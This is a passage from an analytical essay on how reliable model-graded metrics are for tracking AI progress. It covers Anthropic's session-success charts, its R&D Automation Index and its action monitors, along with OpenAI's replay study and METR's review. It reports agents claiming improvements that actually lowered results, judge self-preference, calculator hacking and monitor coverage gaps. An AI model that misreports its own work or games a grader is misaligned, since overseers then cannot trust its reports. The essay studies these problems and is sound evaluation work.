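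A control task supports this explanation. The agent had to meet five written requirements, such as exactly three sign-up steps and 40 to 80 words of text, and anyone could check them by reading the files. On this task, the judge accepted no unproductive edits, while half of the edits accepted on the agent's own verdict were unproductive. A judge that reads a transcript can apparently do well when the transcript contains the answer, but the agent's claims were uninformative even then.

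In one run, an agent claimed that each of its six edits was an improvement. The first three raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, but the next three, which included a testimonial and other social proof, lowered them to 91. A chart of the agent's claims would have shown steady progress throughout.

### Using self-reports to find cases

Self-reports are more promising for deciding which outputs to inspect. If an agent reports that it tends to skip a check when a customer is in a hurry, the company can search the archive for such conversations and have people or a judge grade them. If the report is wrong, the company loses only the time spent checking.

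Zeng and colleagues tried something similar with a model that searched for unsafe behaviour in other models. Before each of 100 scenarios, the model under test described its blind spots and the kind of pressure most likely to make it misbehave. The searching model used these answers to plan its attack. It drew somewhat worse behaviour from Llama and Qwen when it had the self-reports, but most of the differences were within the margin of error, and the researchers claim no clear benefit. The main argument for using self-reports this way is therefore that they are easy to collect, since their benefit is unproven.

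The number of problems found this way depends on how much the agent reveals, so it does not measure how often problems occur. If a new version describes its weaknesses more openly, the company may find more bad outputs even if they have become rarer. To estimate a rate, the company can use the self-reports as the filter in a stratified sample.

The evidence doesn't support using self-reports alone to track how an agent's behaviour changes over time. Each new version of the agent rates itself, so the rater changes whenever the agent does. A sudden shift in self-reports after an update is still a good reason to re-score a random sample of outputs from before and after the update. Steady self-reports are weak evidence that behaviour hasn't changed, since an agent that always reports success will produce them too.

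## Trends that developers have published from their own logs

Some developers now publish trends that a model has extracted from their internal records. Anthropic has published several, most of which show Claude doing more work or doing it better. The earlier ones appear in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

### Session success in Claude Code

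Anthropic's staff do much of their programming with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A Claude model grades each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic divides the tasks into four levels, from trivial to open-ended, and plots the success rate for releases from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025.

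The essay defines success but doesn't identify the judge version. The figures could be live scores from several versions of Claude, or one version could have re-scored all the sessions. A simple calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose the judge made no mistakes in November and recognised every real success in May, but wrongly passed some of May's failures:

| Share of May's failures wrongly passed | True success rate in May | True rise since November |
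|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 50 points |
| 10% | 73% | 47 points |
| 30% | 66% | 40 points |
| 50% | 52% | 26 points |
| 68% | 26% | none |

In Pombal and colleagues' study of self-preference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed 30% of its own failures on programming tests. If the judge was that lenient in May, a rise of 40 points would still remain. To explain the whole trend, the judge would have to pass about two thirds of failed sessions in May after passing none in November, which seems unlikely. However, an unchanged judge's error rate could still rise, since a stronger agent's mistakes may be harder to spot.

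If the judge was equally lenient in both months, the published figures understate the improvement. If it passed 10% of failures each month, for example, the published rates of 26% and 76% would correspond to true rates of about 18% and 73%, a rise of about 56 points rather than 50.

Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations in these rates. They could also cause a lasting trend, because "open-ended" covers tasks of very different difficulty. An agent whose success rate stayed at 90% on easier open-ended tasks and 10% on harder ones would have an overall rate of 26% if a fifth of the tasks were easier. For the overall rate to reach 76%, the share of easier tasks would have to rise to more than four fifths. A rise to two fifths seems more plausible, and would add 16 points.

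The chart may indicate how large these effects are, because it shows Claude Mythos Preview twice, once for a period of internal access and once after that. If the model's weights were the same in both periods, any difference in its success rate must come from something else, such as the workload, the surrounding software or the judge.

Users' habits may also have changed. A session without corrections may mean the agent's work was right, or that nobody checked it closely. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, even on the hardest tasks. But it also says human code review has become a bottleneck, so some of the decline may reflect less checking. The judge also uses corrections to decide whether a session succeeded, so the fall in corrections isn't independent evidence for the success rate.

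A test that needs no judge gives better evidence that Claude has improved. With each release, Anthropic gives Claude the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it is a poor measure of how many ordinary sessions succeed. Still, these results make it hard to believe that the rise in session success came entirely from the judge or the workload.

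### Choosing the next step in old research sessions

Anthropic also used replay to test whether Claude was getting better at research decisions. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before the session got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

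Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. Every model faced the same moments, so the mix of problems could not have caused the difference. Chance is harder to rule out. If the two models' wins were unrelated, the 13-point difference would have a standard error of about 6 points and a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 25 points. The models probably tended to win on the same moments, which would make the estimate more precise, but calculating how much more requires the individual verdicts.

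A win rate above 50% does not mean that Claude generally chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic selected moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Anthropic says this makes the test unsuitable for a like-for-like comparison with people. In another 127 moments, reported in a footnote, the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If moments with room for improvement made up a tenth of all decisions, a model that won 64% of those and 20% of the rest would win about 24% overall.

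Anthropic presents the second set as a check for judge bias. It usefully shows that the judge doesn't always prefer Claude's suggestion. But a judge that favours newer Claude models over older ones would distort the trend, and a single figure of about 20% for the models together can't reveal that bias. Win rates for each model on the strong moments would be more informative. If Mythos Preview also beat Opus 4.5 there, the improvement would be less likely to depend on how Anthropic picked the detours. A judge from another model family could be used to check for self-preference.

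Another difficulty is that the judge has the result of the researcher's choice but not of the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out. A suggestion that looks sensible might have failed for a reason that was missing from the information available to the model and the judge. Anthropic could test this on problems that take few resources to continue from the same point, by having an agent try both steps and comparing the results.

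### Searching old code changes for known bugs

In another retrospective test, using past changes to the company's code, Anthropic estimated that its current automated code reviewer, which is also Claude, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents before they reached users. This result depends less on a judge's opinion than the other two do, because the incidents really happened.

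The catch rate doesn't show how useful the reviewer is without the number of false warnings, which is missing. A reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug. The result also may not apply to bugs in general, because the bugs that led to incidents had already escaped the checks in use at the time.

With both figures, this archive would suit a long series of measurements. Each new version of the reviewer could review the same changes, and the known bugs would be fixed reference points, provided that the fixes were not in later models' training data.

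### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a broader measure, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built it by examining internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI:

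| Level | Claude's part in the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | None |
| AL3 | Does large portions of a task under a person's close direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | Works with no person involved |

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated without leading in most of it. Anthropic found no area of work at AL5.

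Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in this and the lack of a standard method. Neither Mint's account nor Ghaffary's, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the rating model's version or compares its ratings with human ones.

The series probably relies on retrospective ratings. Anthropic introduced the index as a prototype in September, but *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes a chart that goes back to August 2025. Rating old records would let Anthropic use one version of Claude for every month. The chart doesn't prove that it did, though, because the company could have collected ratings while developing the index.

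A change of judge could have a large effect on the index because it counts only work above a threshold. Suppose the autonomy of each piece of work follows a bell curve. For the share above the AL4 threshold to rise from 1% to 26%, the curve has to move up by about 1.7 standard deviations. If a more lenient judge accounted for half a standard deviation of that, the original judge would have put August's share at about 13%. Sunkavalli found a larger shift, 0.74 standard deviations, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on student essays, and a shift that size would reduce August's share to about 8%. By this rough calculation, the index would still have risen a lot, but the published 26% could be two or three times too high if the judge changed.

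The meaning of "26% of the work" also depends on the unit. *When AI builds itself* describes Claude doing jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, including more than 800 fixes in April that greatly reduced one class of errors. If the index counts tasks, this extra work raises Claude's share even if people lead as many tasks as before. Suppose Claude led 10 of 1,000 tasks in February, and by August staff had given it another 338 that would previously have been left undone. Claude would then lead 26% of all tasks, although people still led the same 990. Weighting tasks by the time a person would need could give a very different share.

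The same problem affects simpler counts. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. These figures can be calculated without a judge, but they still don't show how much of the research Claude leads.

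The records may also be uneven, because Slack messages cover only the work that people discuss. If staff now write detailed instructions for agents where they used to solve a problem without discussing it, the archive will contain more evidence of AI involvement than before. Conversely, an agent may do a lot of work that produces only one short message. Anthropic could check for both errors by following a random sample of projects from start to finish and having the people who did the work rate Claude's part in it.

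### The Economic Index

Anthropic has published several editions of the Anthropic Economic Index, which covers customers' use of Claude. The first, in February 2025, divided conversations into augmentation, in which a person and Claude work together, and automation, in which Claude performs the task directly. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that augmentation accounted for 57% and automation for 43%.

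The January 2026 edition used conversations from November 2025. Anthropic reported that augmentation had risen to just over half since the September edition, though it was still slightly lower than in the first edition. Both changes are small enough that a different classifier could have caused them. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios that the distinction between delegating a task and batting it back and forth is "subtle". If a fifth of conversations are borderline, and a new version of the classifier labels 35% of those as augmentation where the old version labelled 60%, the overall figure falls by five points.

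Anthropic has also changed what its classifiers measure. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer new questions about anonymised transcripts, covering users' and Claude's skills, task complexity, Claude's autonomy, its success, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. These measures start with conversations from November 2025. To extend them further back, Anthropic would have to ask the same questions about older transcripts, if it still has them.

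Even with a fixed classifier, the success measure would need adjusting for the mix of tasks, because Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The product also affects the results, since Anthropic's data come from both Claude.ai, which mostly reflects consumer use, and its API, which mostly reflects business use. Combining the two would make growth in business use look like a change in how people work with Claude.

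### Monitoring figures and a series from OpenAI

Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index with several other metrics that it plans to update regularly. One concerns a monitor that checks each agent's actions before they take effect. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000.

If that rate doubles next year, Anthropic could run the old and new monitors on the same stored decisions to see whether a stricter monitor was the cause. However, nobody can see what a blocked action would have done, so later reviewers have to judge it from the agent's plan.

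Another monitor examines transcripts after the event. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and people review about 50 of the most serious cases, or one for every 2,000 flagged. Their verdicts can show whether the most serious warnings are justified, but not how much misbehaviour the monitor misses. To estimate that, they would need a stratified sample that included unflagged transcripts, most of them from those that came closest to being flagged.

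OpenAI's replay study contains the nearest equivalent from another developer. It reports how often successive models misbehaved in real traffic and how OpenAI graded them. This rules out more explanations than Anthropic's session-success chart does. For example, calculator hacking rose threefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which is too large an increase to attribute to the mix of conversations alone. OpenAI also had little reason to exaggerate the increase, since it is unflattering.

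### What outside reviewers have been able to check

Models are useful as raters because they can review more work than people can. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, far more than people could follow. Using models also helps protect customers' privacy, since a model can produce totals without employees reading individual conversations. Privacy is less of an obstacle for the session-success series, because those sessions belong to Anthropic's own staff and people at the company could grade a sample.

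Outsiders have few sources besides what developers publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks may not reflect how much real work companies automate. They propose other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. A company could calculate this share from its accounts without using a model as a judge, but it would also change with chip prices and researchers' pay.

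METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had much better access. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, other internal data and interviews with staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This supports the view that Claude's contribution to research has grown, but it doesn't validate the 26% figure, because the same acceleration could occur with a larger or smaller share of the work at AL4.

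METR also collected employees' own estimates of how much AI increased their output. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In METR's informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model gave an average of about 12 times. These figures don't establish a threefold rise, because the questions, the respondents and the type of average all differed. Anthropic thought the true gain in March was somewhat lower than the poll suggested, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites the organisation's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

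Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

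Reviewers who see unpublished material can still disagree with the developer. After reading a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

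McCandlish's argument is reasonable for research methods, but it applies much less to the measurements. A competitor would learn little about training a model from the version of the judge, the number of sessions graded each month, or how often the judge disagreed with people. Anthropic could publish these without releasing any transcripts.

It also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its own employees'. They could test the session-success trend directly by drawing random open-ended sessions from November and May and having people grade them blind. With 100 sessions from each month, the estimated change would have a margin of error of about 12 points. That would be enough to distinguish a true rise of 50 points from one of 26, if the graders could tell from the records whether the work had succeeded.
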